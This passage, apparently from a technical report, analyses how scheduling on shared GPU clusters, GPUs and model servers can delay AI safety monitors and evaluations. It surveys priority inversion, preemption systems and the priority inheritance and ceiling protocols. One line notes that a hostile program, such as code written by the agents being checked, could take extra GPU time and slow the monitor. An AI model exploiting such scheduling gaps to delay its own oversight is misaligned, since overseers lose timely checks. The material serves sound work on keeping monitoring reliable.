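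Some developers still seem to rank evaluation below training. The *Hermes 4 Technical Report* (2025), from the model developer Nous Research, notes that evaluating a larger model could take several days on one server. To avoid blocking "more critical training jobs", Nous Research gave each evaluation one worker that the scheduler couldn't evict and as many preemptible workers as the cluster had room for. When training needed GPUs, the preemptible workers stopped and rejoined the queue.

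This arrangement makes the finishing time uncertain, but it limits how late the result can be once the protected worker has started. If an evaluation takes four days on one server and divides evenly, it would take six hours on 16 (these figures are again invented). The result would then arrive between six hours and four days after the protected worker starts, depending on how busy training is. A team with a deadline in two days couldn't rely on having it in time.

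In reinforcement learning, an evaluation may never enter the cluster's queue. *Miles v0.1* (2026) describes training software in which some GPUs generate the model's attempts at tasks and others update its weights. If these two stages take turns, evaluation can run on the generating GPUs during the updates and barely slow training. If both stages run continuously, any evaluation on those GPUs takes time away from generating training data. Miles also supports a separate group of GPUs for evaluation.

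When an evaluation shares GPUs with the training run it is meant to check, the two compete for them. The cluster's scheduler may treat both as one job with one priority, so its records wouldn't show that the evaluation was waiting. Training in Miles also continues if an evaluation fails, so a missing result doesn't stop the run.

A priority inversion can be deliberate. *Optimizing Effective Training Time for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2026) describes a scheduler that evicts running jobs to make room for higher-priority work. Because evictions waste so much training, the engineers let a team's administrator set how many minutes the team's jobs can wait for capacity to free up on its own. A high-priority job then waits for lower-priority ones, but only up to that limit. An administrator who sets 60 minutes in effect accepts a blocking time of up to an hour. A wait that long would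 be fine for an evaluation due tomorrow, but it would use up the whole hour that OpenAI's published targets allow for an alert and a decision.

### Google's opposite ranking for monitoring

Google's Borg, which schedules most kinds of work in the company's data centres, gives monitoring the highest priority, followed by production, batch and best effort (Verma, Pedrosa and colleagues, 2015, *Large-scale cluster management at Google with Borg*). Production includes services such as Gmail and web search. When there is no room for a high-priority task, Borg kills lower-priority ones, starting with the lowest.

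Monitoring here means checking whether services work, not whether a model behaves safely. Almost every task on Borg publishes information about its health and performance, and Borg restarts tasks that stop responding. Other tools alert staff when a service misses its targets. Borg ranks monitoring first, probably because monitoring would otherwise lose its machines during an overload, when staff most need to know what is going wrong.

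Borg combines these priorities with quotas. Google limits production-level quota to the capacity that actually exists, so a production job within its quota should normally run. Borg immediately rejects any job without enough quota. Everyone has unlimited quota at priority zero, but a job may wait in the queue because there isn't room for it. The Shanghai evaluations were in much the same position as these priority-zero jobs, since they were easy to submit but had no assurance of when they would run. Borg attaches a "why pending?" note to waiting jobs, which could help an evaluation team distinguish a shortage of GPUs from a request that fits the cluster poorly.

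A laboratory could copy Borg's ranking fairly easily. Kubernetes descends from Borg and, as *ModelLess* notes, continues its practice of evicting lower-priority work. But the ranking would displace more work on an AI cluster. Checking the health of services presumably takes a small part of Google's capacity, whereas OpenAI estimates safety monitoring at about 20% of the inference compute it covers. Evictions are also more disruptive on an AI cluster. Borg typically starts a task in about 25 seconds, and killing one task usually leaves the rest of a service running. A gang-scheduled training run needs all its GPUs, so a top-priority evaluation could stop a thousand-GPU run by taking one GPU.

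## How capability work delays a monitor on the same GPU

Other work on the same GPU can still slow a safety monitor after it has cleared the cluster's queue. Each delay typically lasts milliseconds or less, but a single review can encounter thousands of them and may then take several times as long. These delays also add to the backlogs described earlier. If sharing halves the speed of 200 monitoring GPUs, they do only 100 GPU-hours' worth of reviews each hour.

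### When sharing a chip is realistic

Large training runs usually fill whole GPUs, so a monitor is unlikely to share a chip with one. Sharing makes more sense where a GPU would otherwise be partly idle. *LithOS* (Coppock, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the GPUs in a Meta service running advertising models averaged 27% utilisation over a week. The models have to answer quickly, so Meta keeps them loaded and processes requests in small batches, which can't keep a GPU busy. *Towards Efficient and Practical GPU Multitasking in the Era of LLM* (Xing, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) argues that GPUs now need to run several jobs at once, as CPUs have done for decades.

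Small monitors are the most likely to share a GPU with a separate job. A classifier with 7 billion parameters needs about 14 gigabytes for its weights at two bytes per parameter, which leaves most of an 80-gigabyte GPU free for a small training run or another model. A monitor built on a large model is more likely to share the model itself, sending its requests to the same server that users and agents use. Laboratories don't seem to have published how often either happens.

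### Why a high-priority stream still waits

A GPU runs a model as a long sequence of kernels, small programs that each do one step, such as a matrix multiplication. A kernel consists of many thread blocks that can run in parallel. The hardware places these blocks on the GPU's streaming multiprocessors, the units that do the arithmetic. An NVIDIA A100, a common data-centre GPU, has 108 of these multiprocessors.

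Programs send kernels to the GPU through streams, which are queues whose commands run in order. A program can give one stream a higher priority than another, and the hardware then places the higher-priority stream's waiting blocks first. But it doesn't remove blocks that are already running. If a training kernel has filled the chip, a monitor's kernel must wait for some of the training blocks to finish, even if its stream has higher priority.

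One such wait would hardly matter, but the waits add up because a model's kernels mostly run one after another, with a short gap before the next one reaches the GPU. During that gap the GPU has no high-priority work, so it fills up with training blocks, and the monitor's next kernel has to wait again. Gilman and Walls (2021) call this "compounded delay" in *Characterizing Concurrency Mechanisms for NVIDIA GPUs under Deep Learning Workloads*.

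Suppose a monitor runs 1,000 kernels of 20 microseconds each, or 20 milliseconds in total (these numbers are invented). If every kernel waits 0.1 milliseconds for training blocks, the total rises to 120 milliseconds. Each wait is a true priority inversion. It is bounded, because the training block keeps running and soon finishes, but many short waits can still add up to a long delay.

Gilman and Walls measured the effect on an RTX 3090, a consumer card. They ran a training job alongside 5,000 consecutive inference requests, using five image-recognition models in turn, and gave inference the high-priority stream. Average response times rose to about 2 times normal for ResNet-50, 3 times for ResNet-152, 4 times for VGG-19 and 1.75 times for DenseNet-201. The results were almost always about the same as with NVIDIA's Multi-Process Service (MPS), which lets separate programs run kernels simultaneously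 and had no priorities at that time.

These models are tiny by current standards, so the figures are mainly of historical interest. But the cause persists, and more recent tests on data-centre GPUs show delays of a similar size.

### Time slices and partitions

By default, separate programs on an NVIDIA GPU take turns. Each runs alone for a slice of about two milliseconds, then the GPU interrupts it, even in the middle of a kernel. Khodabandehlou, Alizadeh and colleagues tested this on an A100 in *Berth* (2026). A tiny kernel took 0.05 milliseconds on its own and typically 0.27 milliseconds when it shared the GPU with a program whose kernels lasted 61 milliseconds. The worst case was 2.26 milliseconds, roughly one slice plus the time to switch.

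Time slicing therefore limits each wait, but it treats all programs equally. A training job gets every other slice, plus any time when the monitor pauses between kernels. In one test, ResNet-50 requests had to finish within 15 milliseconds while the same GPU trained BERT-large, an older language model. When the requests had the GPU to themselves, 97.3% finished on time, compared with 64.9% under time slicing. With MPS, none did, even when the requests had the higher priority. MPS now has a priority setting, but it is only a hint to NVIDIA's software and doesn't stop blocks that are already running.

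NVIDIA's Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) instead divides a chip into up to seven partitions, each with its own computing units and memory. Reserving a partition for a monitor protects it well, but nobody else can use that partition while the monitor is idle, and it may be too small when the monitor is busy. In a test by Khodabandehlou and colleagues, a language model with only half a billion parameters missed its targets on every request under heavy load on one seventh of an A100. Resizing the partitions takes more than five seconds, so an operator can't do it for each request.

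### Competition for memory and bandwidth

A monitor's model also has to fit in the GPU's memory alongside the other job's data, which stays there even when that job isn't running. Gilman and Walls found that when two programs together needed more memory than the GPU had, the second one crashed. If a low-priority training job holds 70 of 80 gigabytes, a monitor that needs 14 can't start, whatever its priority. This is a priority inversion over memory instead of computing time, and it can last as long as the training job does.

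The training job could give back some memory. In *Colocating ML Inference and Training with Fast GPU Memory Handover*, Wang, Wang and colleagues describe a system in which training adjusts its memory use within a few milliseconds when inference needs more.

Jobs that fit in memory can still slow each other down by competing for memory bandwidth, the rate at which the chip can read its memory. According to *Hummingbird* (2026), systems that divide the computing units between jobs do not control memory bandwidth or the shared cache.

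In *XSched*, Shen, Han and colleagues (2025) measured this kind of competition on two devices that combine a GPU with a separate AI processor. They gave one task top priority on the AI processor while low-priority work ran on both processors. The slowest 1% of that task's runs still took at least 1.67 times as long as normal on one device and 1.55 times on the other, because the GPU shared the AI processor's memory and power supply. When the scheduler could also pause the GPU's work, those figures fell to 1.18 and 1.09.

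*Strait* (Zhao and Georgantas, 2026) found a larger effect between two models sharing one GPU, an NVIDIA L4. ResNet-50 had the higher priority, but in one case it took more than 3.6 times as long as normal when it ran alongside RoBERTa, a language model. Its kernels ran more slowly, and the gaps between them grew more than sixfold as new blocks waited for room. Alongside a lighter model, it took 1.79 times as long as normal. In some tests, the high-priority model slowed down more than the low-priority one.

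Their system, Strait, deals with this before a batch of requests starts, since it can't take the batch back afterwards. It estimates how long the batch will take by adding four parts:

- the time the batch would take alone
- the wait to copy its data to the GPU
- the slowdown from other batches on the GPU
- the time it has already spent in the queue

Strait starts a batch only if it should finish on time without making any running batch of equal or higher priority late. A high-priority batch may therefore make low-priority ones late. Whenever a batch finishes, Strait compares the actual slowdown with its estimate and adjusts the model that produced the estimate.

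Zhao and Georgantas overloaded the GPUs to compare Strait with schedulers that ignored interference or reacted only after it occurred. Strait reduced the share of high-priority requests that missed their deadlines by 1.02 to 11.18 percentage points. Its miss rate for low-priority requests was at most 0.61 points higher than the best alternative's.

A similar approach could suit a small classifier whose running time hardly varies. It would be harder to use with a monitor that writes out its reasoning, because the length of its answer isn't known in advance.

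### Interrupting running work

Finer preemption shortens the wait for each kernel. How much it helps depends on what the scheduler can stop. Shen and colleagues tested their system, XSched, on an older NVIDIA data-centre GPU where a low-priority job was running kernels of half a millisecond and had up to eight on the GPU at a time. All the following waits are 99th percentiles, so 99% of waits were no longer:

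| What the scheduler can stop | Wait before urgent work can start |
|---|---|
| Only kernels it hasn't yet sent to the GPU | about 4 ms |
| Also kernels waiting on the GPU | about 0.5 ms |
| Also the running kernel | 0.032 ms |

With the last method, the wait no longer depends on how long the low-priority kernels run. The method slowed tasks on this GPU by about 3%, and it relies on an undocumented feature of NVIDIA's driver that a later version could remove.

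XSched also improved Triton, NVIDIA's software for serving models. Shen and colleagues sent occasional high-priority requests to one copy of BERT-large while a second copy handled a constant stream of low-priority ones. At the 99th percentile, the high-priority requests took 1.53 times as long as they did alone. Triton's priority setting reduced this ratio only to 1.51, whereas XSched reduced it to 1.07. A laboratory that only marked its monitor as high priority in software like this might barely reduce the monitor's delay.

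*GPREEMPT* (Fan, Ren and colleagues, 2025) reports preemption within 40 microseconds. The system gets a hint that urgent work is coming and begins to clear the GPU while the data for that work is still being prepared. It requires a modified driver. When Khodabandehlou and colleagues reran one of the paper's tests, the low-priority job delayed each urgent request by 153 microseconds, compared with 631 microseconds under ordinary time slicing. The low-priority job lost 19% of its speed.

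Another method is to make the kernels shorter. LithOS launches the same kernel several times, and each launch runs only some of the thread blocks. A kernel with 64 blocks might become two launches of 32, and urgent work can start between them.

LithOS also lends idle computing units to other jobs. Coppock and colleagues acknowledge that this can cause priority inversion when the owner needs its units back before the borrower has finished. Splitting work into shorter pieces reduces that wait. When inference and training shared a GPU, the slowest inference requests were 4.7 times as fast under LithOS as under MPS, and 1.18 times as fast as under the best earlier research system.

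Chip designers could build faster preemption into the hardware. Guan and colleagues redesigned an open-source accelerator so that it could switch tasks between individual instructions. On a prototype, this shortened delays from priority inversion by a factor of 250 and delays from criticality inversion by a factor of 300, with less than 5% overhead. Their accelerator is much simpler than a data-centre GPU. Real-time engineers have also put a lock on the whole GPU, so that only one task can use it at a time. *Unleashing the Power of Preemptive Priority-based Scheduling for Real-Time GPU Tasks* (2024) compares this approach with preemption.

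Even a four-millisecond wait would be negligible next to OpenAI's 30-minute alert target if the monitor waited only once per review. The gaps between the monitor's kernels are the greater problem, and fast preemption doesn't necessarily solve it. XSched, for example, schedules kernel by kernel, so training can resume in every gap.

Berth closes those gaps. A small program between the training job and the driver holds back new training kernels from the start of an urgent request until half a millisecond after it ends. At other times, it lets only about a millisecond of training work queue up. It also cuts the training job's time slices to half a millisecond, in case a long kernel is already running when a request arrives. The longest delay to a request is then:

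min(*f* + *k*, *n* × *s*) + *n* × *c*

Here *f* is the limit on queued training work, *k* is the length of the longest training kernel, *n* is the number of turns that training gets during the request, *s* is the length of its slice and *c* is the time a switch takes, about 0.2 milliseconds. If a training job has a 62.8-millisecond kernel and gets five turns (an invented number), the delay is at most 3.5 milliseconds, or about 11 milliseconds with the normal two-millisecond slices. This is a blocking time for a single GPU, and it holds only if Berth correctly predicts how long the training kernels run.

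Khodabandehlou and colleagues compared Berth with other methods in 31 scenarios, each with one or more urgent models and at least one background job, usually training:

| How the GPU is shared | Urgent requests on time | Background job's speed, compared with running alone |
|---|---|---|
| Not shared | 97.9% | 100% |
| Berth | 95.8% | 48% |
| MIG partitions | 88.4% | 14% |
| XSched | 71.3% | 42% |
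| Time slicing | 48.9% | 51% |
| MPS with priority | 24.3% | 72% |
| MPS | 3.8% | 84% |

XSched's figures count four scenarios that it could not run as zero. In the others, 81.9% of requests were on time.

Even good preemption doesn't stop high-priority requests from delaying one another. In a comparison by Zhao and Georgantas, 0.043% of high-priority requests missed their deadlines under XSched when most of the load was low-priority, but 2.07% did when most of it was high-priority. A laboratory that ran many top-priority monitors on the same GPU could have the same problem.

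Berth also assumes that the operator trusts every job on the GPU. A program can change the length of its own time slice without special permission, so a hostile program could take more than its share of GPU time. This would be a serious weakness if the monitor shared the GPU with code written by the AI agents it was checking.

### Sharing a language-model server

Sharing a GPU delays language models especially badly because they generate text one token at a time, and each token requires another pass through the model's kernels. Khodabandehlou and colleagues ran two or more small Qwen models beside a background training job on an A100. Each request had to produce its first token within 250 milliseconds and then average no more than 25 milliseconds per token. The worst-performing model met both targets on at most 3.1% of its requests with time slicing or MPS, and on at least 99.8% with Berth.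 Under Berth, the training job ran at 17% to 38% of its normal speed.

Berth runs training in the slack before each token's deadline. If a token needs 15 of its 25 milliseconds, training can have part of the remaining ten. Berth can't pause training whenever a language model is busy, because the model is busy almost all the time, and training kept no more than 5% of its speed under that rule.

Newer hardware helped the small models but not larger ones. On a GH200, which contains the later H100 GPU, time slicing met both targets on 91.3% of requests to the small models. With a 7-billion-parameter model, it met both on between 1.9% and 46.3% of requests.

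When a monitor and a capability workload use the same copy of a model, their requests reach the GPU through a single program, the model server, which often combines them in the same kernels. Stream priorities and time slices therefore can't separate the requests, and their order depends on the server's own scheduler.

A server first reads a request's prompt, processing many tokens in parallel, and then generates the answer token by token. Each generation step normally produces one token for every request in the current batch.

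A long prompt can delay the requests that arrive after it. Suppose a server reads 20,000 tokens a second (the numbers in this example are invented). An agent sends a 100,000-token prompt, which takes five seconds to read, and a 500-token monitoring request arrives just afterwards. The monitoring request would take 25 milliseconds to read on its own, but if the server finishes the agent's prompt first, the request waits nearly five seconds. Giving the monitor a higher priority doesn't help, because the server has already started the long prompt and won't interrupt it.

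Many servers can split a long prompt into chunks. With 2,000-token chunks, the server could switch to another request every 0.1 seconds. This mainly helps requests that are already generating text, since the server can produce their next tokens alongside each chunk. A new monitoring request could still wait for all 50 chunks if the server processes prompts in order of arrival. The wait falls to about 0.1 seconds only if the server also puts the monitor's prompt first.

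Chunks also slow the monitor's answer. If a step normally takes 20 milliseconds but takes 100 when it includes a chunk, a 20-token verdict takes two seconds instead of 0.4. Smaller chunks would reduce this delay, but the server would process long prompts less efficiently.

The requests also share the server's KV cache, its store of intermediate results. When the cache is full, a new monitoring request can't start until another request finishes or the server evicts one. Evicting by priority ends this inversion quickly, but if the server discards the results for the agent's 100,000-token prompt, it later needs another five seconds to reread the prompt. The server could instead copy the results to the computer's main memory, which takes time and uses space there.

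Cache eviction can also delay monitoring. If a capability workload's requests push a 100,000-token conversation out of the cache, Anthropic's self-assessment check of that conversation takes more than five seconds instead of a fraction of a second.

Giving monitors top priority is less attractive when their prompts are the long ones, as with the agent transcripts that METR reviewed. At 20,000 tokens a second, a one-million-token transcript takes at least 50 seconds to read, and under strict priority no other new prompt on that server could start until it finished. An operator with waiting customers therefore has a reason to rank reviews last, and if it does, a delayed review isn't a priority inversion.

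The operator could instead give monitoring a fixed share of every chunk. If that share were a quarter, the same transcript would take at least 200 seconds, but other prompts could continue at three quarters of normal speed.

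## How priority inheritance and priority ceilings work, and what they guarantee

The 1990 paper *Priority Inheritance Protocols* describes priority inheritance and priority ceilings as a few rules for jobs that share locks on one processor, and gives the longest time an urgent job can wait under those rules.

### Priority inheritance

The rules for inheritance are:

1. The processor runs the highest-priority job that is able to run. A job that asks for a lock has to wait if another job holds it.
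2. While a job is holding up more urgent jobs, it runs at the priority of the most urgent of them.
3. Inheritance passes along a chain. If a low-priority job is holding up a middle-priority job, which is holding up a high-priority job, the low-priority job runs at the high priority.
4. When a job leaves a critical section, it goes back to the priority it had on entering. The most urgent job waiting for the lock can then continue.

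Rule 4 turned out to be wrong for jobs that hold several locks, but it works when each job holds only one. In the three-job example from 1980, inheritance changes the order of events:

1. The low-priority job takes the lock.
2. The high-priority job arrives, takes the processor and asks for the lock. It has to wait, so the low-priority job inherits its priority and resumes.
3. The middle-priority job arrives but can't take the processor, because the job holding the lock now outranks it.
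4. The low-priority job releases the lock and returns to its own priority. The high-priority job takes the lock and runs until it finishes.
5. The middle-priority job runs, followed by the rest of the low-priority job.

With the same figures as before, the high-priority job now waits two milliseconds instead of ten seconds. This is direct blocking, because the job is waiting for a lock that another job holds. The middle-priority job also waits up to two milliseconds, although it never uses the lock. Sha and colleagues call this push-through blocking. It is unavoidable, because running the middle-priority job at that point would delay the high-priority job.

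The longest possible wait depends on *n*, the number of lower-priority jobs that could block the urgent job, and *m*, the number of locks through which they could do so. Under inheritance, the urgent job waits for at most min(*n*, *m*) critical sections, for two reasons:

- Each lower-priority job can block it only once. The lower-priority job must already be in a critical section when the urgent job arrives. Once it leaves that section, the urgent job can preempt it, so it has no chance to enter another.
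- Each lock can block it only once, because only one job can be holding the lock when the urgent job arrives.

With three lower-priority jobs and four locks, for example, the urgent job waits for at most three critical sections.

Inheritance leaves two problems. The first is that waits can add up. Suppose a low-priority job has taken lock A, and a middle-priority job has preempted it and taken lock B. A high-priority job that needs A and then B has to wait for both jobs, one after the other.

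The other problem is deadlock. Suppose the low-priority job takes lock B, and the high-priority job then preempts it, takes lock A and tries to take B. The low-priority job resumes and tries to take A. Each job now waits forever for the other, and changing their priorities can't help. Programmers can prevent deadlock by making every job take locks in the same order, but inheritance alone doesn't prevent it.

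### Priority ceilings

The ceiling protocol prevents both problems by sometimes making a job wait for a free lock. It keeps inheritance and adds the rule that a job can take a lock only if its priority is higher than the ceilings of all the locks that other jobs hold. Otherwise it waits, and the job that holds the lock with the highest ceiling inherits the waiting job's priority.

In the example with locks A and B, the high-priority job is the most urgent user of both, so both ceilings equal its priority. The jobs now run as follows:

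1. The low-priority job takes A.
2. The middle-priority job arrives, takes the processor and asks for B. B is free, but the job's priority is not higher than A's ceiling, so it has to wait. The low-priority job resumes at the middle priority.
3. The high-priority job arrives, takes the processor and asks for A. It has to wait, and the low-priority job inherits its priority.
4. The low-priority job releases A. The high-priority job takes A and later B without waiting again, and finishes.
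5. The middle-priority job finishes, followed by the low-priority job.

In step 2, the middle-priority job waits even though lock B is free, which is called ceiling blocking. The wait is useful because if the job had taken B, the high-priority job would have had to wait twice.

Under this protocol, a job waits for at most one critical section of one lower-priority job, however many jobs and locks there are. To see why, suppose two lower-priority jobs both held locks that could block an urgent job. The one that took its lock second must have had a priority above the ceiling of the first one's lock. That ceiling must be at least as high as the urgent job's priority, because otherwise the lock couldn't block the urgent job. The second job would therefore outrank the urgent job, contradicting the assumption that its priority is lower.

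The same rule prevents deadlock. While one job holds a lock, another job can take a lock only if its own priority is above the ceiling of the first job's lock, which means it never uses that lock. The two jobs therefore can't end up waiting for each other. Sha and colleagues also proved that longer cycles of waiting jobs can't form.

The protocol can still cause unnecessary waits. If the high-priority job in the example had never arrived, the middle-priority job would have waited for B without any benefit. Sha and colleagues sketched refinements that avoid some of these waits, but the main one doesn't shorten the longest possible wait.

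According to Locke's *Priority Inheritance* (2002), the original ceiling protocol took a lot of work to build, and no commercial operating system offered it. Operating systems used a simpler version, which raises a job's priority to the ceiling as soon as it takes the lock, even if no other job is waiting. Lampson and Redell had suggested much the same in 1980. In the example, the low-priority job would run at the high priority from the moment it took A, so the other two jobs couldn't start until it released A. On one processor, the worst-case wait is the same as under the original protocol.

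### Testing whether deadlines will hold

Once engineers know the longest possible wait, they can check in advance whether jobs will finish on time. The test in the 1990 paper is for tasks that recur at fixed intervals, where each run has to finish before the next is due. Tasks with shorter intervals have higher priority, and task 1 has the highest. All tasks meet their deadlines if the following holds for every task *i*:

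C₁/T₁ + C₂/T₂ + … + Cᵢ/Tᵢ + Bᵢ/Tᵢ ≤ *i*(2^(1/*i*) − 1)

C is the processor time that one run of a task needs, T is the interval between runs, and B is the time the task may spend blocked. The C/T terms add up to the share of the processor that task *i* and all higher-priority tasks use. The last term on the left counts task *i*'s blocking time as if it were extra work. The limit on the right is 1 for the first task, 0.83 for the second and 0.78 for the third, and it falls towards 0.69 as *i* grows. It drops below 1 after the first task because the tasks' intervals may not be multiples of one another.

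A task set that fails this test may still meet its deadlines. One of the paper's own examples has three tasks:

| Task | C | T | B | Left side | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 100 | 20 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 40 | 150 | 30 | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 100 | 350 | 0 | 0.95 | 0.78 |

Tasks 2 and 3 fail the simpler test, but a more detailed test in the same paper shows that both finish on time. In the worst case, two runs of task 1 (80 units), task 2's own 40 units and 30 units of blocking exactly fill task 2's interval of 150 units. Task 3 finishes at time 300, after three runs of task 1, two runs of task 2 and its own 100 units.

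For the highest-priority task, the test is B₁ ≤ T₁ − C₁. Suppose a monitoring sweep has top priority and needs to run for 10 minutes in every 30. It can tolerate at most 20 minutes of blocking. If its result had to arrive within 15 minutes, the sweep could tolerate only 5 minutes of blocking.

Now suppose the sweep uses three locks, and three lower-priority jobs may each hold one of them for eight minutes. Under inheritance, the sweep could wait 24 minutes and finish four minutes late. Under ceilings, it would wait at most eight minutes and finish 12 minutes early. The paper gives the test only for the ceiling protocol, but the proof treats blocking as extra running time, so the test also works with the longer blocking time under inheritance.

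The blocking that a lower-priority task can tolerate also depends on how much higher-priority work there is. Suppose an evaluation ranks just below the sweep and needs two hours in every eight. The sweep uses 0.33 of the processor and the evaluation 0.25, which leaves about 0.245 under the limit of 0.83. The evaluation can therefore tolerate just under two hours of blocking. This simple test is too strict here, because Sha and colleagues note that the limit rises to 1 when the intervals are exact multiples of one another, as 30 minutes and eight hours are. With that limit, the evaluation can tolerate three hours and 20 minutes.

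### What the guarantees assume

The guarantees limit how many critical sections a job waits for, but not how long each one lasts, which engineers have to find out separately. Brandenburg (2019), in *Multiprocessor Real-Time Locking Protocols*, notes that the usual distinction between bounded and unbounded inversion relies on critical sections being much shorter than whole jobs. If a job holds a resource from start to finish, its entire run is one critical section, and an urgent job that waits for just one such section could still wait for days.

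The 1990 proofs also assume that each job releases all its locks by the time it ends. If a job loops forever while holding a lock, raising its priority makes it run sooner but doesn't make it release the lock.

Jobs also must not pause partway through, for example to wait for a disk. Under the ceiling protocol, a job that pauses *n* times may have to wait for up to *n* + 1 critical sections, because lower-priority jobs can take locks during each pause. A review that stops four times to wait for a tool could be blocked five times.

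Inheritance also requires each lock to have one identifiable holder, so that the scheduler can raise the right job's priority. The Linux kernel documentation's *Lightweight PI-futexes* explicitly states that a lock with inheritance has a single owner and that only the owner may unlock it. Ceilings require someone to work out in advance which jobs may ever use each lock, and to update this information when new jobs appear.

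The assumption of a single processor matters most when a computer has several processors that schedule their jobs separately. Suppose job 3 is running on processor 1 and holds a lock that job 2 needs on processor 2. Job 1, which has the highest priority and never uses the lock, arrives on processor 1 and preempts job 3. Priority inheritance raises job 3 only to job 2's priority, which is below job 1's. A priority ceiling doesn't help either, because the lock's ceiling is also job 2's priority. Job 2 therefore waits until job 1 finishes, even though processor 2 is idle.

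Brandenburg describes a solution in which the lock holder inherits both the waiting job's priority and the right to run on that job's processor. Job 3 could then move to processor 2 and finish its critical section there. Brandenburg and Bastoni proposed this for Linux, whose real-time performance depends heavily on ordinary inheritance, in *The Case for Migratory Priority Inheritance in Linux*.

Ordinary inheritance works when a single scheduler can run any job on any processor. But a job with a raised priority may then take a processor that would have gone to a job with a higher assigned priority than its own. Brandenburg points out that every method of helping a lock holder finish sooner causes short priority inversions of its own.

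### Mars Pathfinder

The best-known case of priority inversion happened in 1997, when the computer on NASA's Mars Pathfinder spacecraft kept resetting after landing. Glenn Reeves, who led the flight software team, explained the cause in a widely circulated email (Reeves (1998), *What really happened on Mars?*).

Pathfinder had one main processor, and part of its software ran in cycles of an eighth of a second. In each cycle, a high-priority task passed on data from the instruments. A task with even higher priority then prepared the next cycle and checked that the data task had finished. The weather instrument's task had a much lower priority but shared a lock with the data task. The lock was inside a standard function of the operating system, VxWorks, and the team hadn't realised that the lock lacked priority inheritance.

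The weather task took the lock, and several medium-priority tasks preempted it before it could finish releasing the lock. The data task then needed the lock and had to wait while the medium-priority tasks kept running. When the checking task found that the data task hadn't finished, it treated this as a serious error and reset the computer. The resets didn't destroy any collected data, but each postponed the rest of the day's activities until the next day.

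The team repeated the same activities on Earth and reproduced the fault in less than 18 hours, using a logging tool that they had deliberately left in the flight software. VxWorks had a priority inheritance option for the lock, but its maker, Wind River, had left it off by default to improve performance. The team couldn't easily turn it on for that lock alone, so they turned it on for every lock of the same type. They first asked Wind River about side effects and tested the change extensively. Reeves reported that the change fixed the problem.

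Pathfinder was an almost ideal case for inheritance. It had one processor, and the lock had a single holder that needed to run only briefly to release it. The faulty setting was easy to miss because the problem occurred only when the spacecraft was collecting weather data and the medium-priority tasks were busy. The team had seen the problem before landing but couldn't reproduce it, and treated it as less urgent than the landing software. Data rates and scientific activity were higher on Mars than in the team's tests.

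Programmers can still make the same mistake. POSIX, a widely used operating system standard, includes both inheritance and the simpler form of ceilings, but The Open Group's *pthread_mutexattr_getprotocol, pthread_mutexattr_setprotocol* specifies that a lock uses neither unless the programmer chooses one.

### The case against inheritance

Yodaiken (2004), in *Against priority inheritance*, argued that inheritance is a poor choice for most real-time projects. Victor Yodaiken's company, FSMLabs, had left it out of the core of its own system, RTLinux. He made four main objections:

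- **Chains of locks.** An urgent job may have to wait for a whole series of critical sections, some in jobs that seem to have nothing to do with it. Adding one new task can link two such chains, so that the longest possible wait becomes the sum of both.
- **Waits with no clear holder.** Suppose the job holding a lock is itself waiting for data from another program. Raising its priority achieves nothing, and the operating system often can't tell which program will send the data.
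- **Overhead.** The system has to stop the urgent job, restart the lock holder at a higher priority and then switch back. If the critical section is very short, it is faster to forbid preemption until it ends.
- **Complexity.** Raising priorities along a chain also means reordering the queues that those jobs are in. The system has to do all this without interruption, which can delay even urgent jobs that don't use the locks.

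Reader-writer locks show how hard the second problem is to fix. They let many jobs read data at once but make a job that wants to change the data wait for all of them. According to Yodaiken, the developers of the Solaris operating system raised the priority of only the first reader. If that reader finished before the others, the rest continued at low priority and the writer kept waiting.

Yodaiken preferred to design software so that urgent jobs rarely wait for locks. For example, if five jobs each read from at most one buffer at a time, a program with ten buffers always has a free one for new data. Where sharing is unavoidable, a single server job can process requests in order of priority. It can also split long requests into parts so that urgent ones don't wait for a long one to finish.

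In a 2002 article, Locke replied to an earlier version of this paper. He accepted most of its technical points but saw them as reasons to use inheritance carefully, not to reject it. In his view, ceilings suit systems where designers know which jobs use each lock, jobs may hold several locks at once, and only the worst case matters. Inheritance doesn't require that knowledge and can add almost no overhead when no job is waiting for a lock, so it suits systems where average speed also matters.

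Locke's company, TimeSys, sold a version of Linux with inheritance. In its test on a heavily loaded computer, turning inheritance on in the kernel cut the largest timing error of a recurring task from about 76 milliseconds to 0.05 milliseconds. This is strong evidence that inheritance can work well in a complex operating system, though TimeSys had a product to sell, as did the company behind Yodaiken's criticism. Locke and Yodaiken agreed on the most practical advice, which was to avoid locks where possible and hold them only briefly.

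### The error in the original rules

Yodaiken also pointed out that rule 4 of the 1990 protocol can bring back unbounded inversion. Suppose a low-priority job takes lock A and then lock B:

1. A high-priority job asks for A and has to wait. The low-priority job inherits its priority.
2. The low-priority job releases B. Under rule 4, it returns to the priority it had when it took B, which was low.
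3. It still holds A, but middle-priority jobs can now preempt it. The high-priority job has to wait for as long as they keep running.

After releasing a lock, the job should run at the higher of its own priority and the priority of the most urgent job waiting for any lock it still holds. The Open Group specifies this rule in the current POSIX standard.

Some systems avoided the error by letting a job keep its highest inherited priority until it had released all its locks. Yodaiken reports that VxWorks originally worked this way. This method protects the high-priority job in the example, but it can delay other jobs unnecessarily. If the high-priority job had been waiting for B instead, the low-priority job would keep the high priority after releasing B, until it released A.

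Gadia, Artho and Bloom (2016), in *Verifying Nested Lock Priority Inheritance in RTEMS with Java Pathfinder*, found the original error and the same workaround in the nested-lock code of RTEMS, a real-time operating system used in satellites and medical devices. They modelled the code with three jobs that each took two locks, and used Java Pathfinder to check the possible orders of events. It detected the inversion in the old method, and the corrected version passed the checks.

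In *Priority Inheritance Protocol Proved Correct* (2019), Zhang, Urban and Wu used Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks every step of a mathematical proof, to prove that a corrected form of inheritance works for any number of jobs and locks. Their main theorem is that once a job has the highest priority, the only jobs that can delay it are those that already held a lock or were waiting for one at that moment, no matter how many lower-priority jobs arrive later.

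They also proved a limit on the total delay, measured in events such as taking and releasing locks. This result assumes that a limited number of new jobs appear and that every job that could cause a delay releases its locks after a limited number of steps. Unlike the 1990 proof, theirs allows a job to release its locks in any order, but it still covers only one processor. The proof applies to a mathematical model, which the team used to add inheritance to a small teaching system, but they didn't verify the system's inheritance code.

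Researchers have also checked the ceiling protocol by computer. Dutertre, in *The Priority Ceiling Protocol*, analysed the original version with PVS, another program for checking proofs. Shi, von Egidy and colleagues (2022), in *Formal Verification of Resource Synchronization Protocol Implementations*, examined the RTEMS code for the simpler version. They found the code had long failed to match the protocol's specification, and proposed a correction.

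## Where boosting the holder helps an oversight job, and where it cannot

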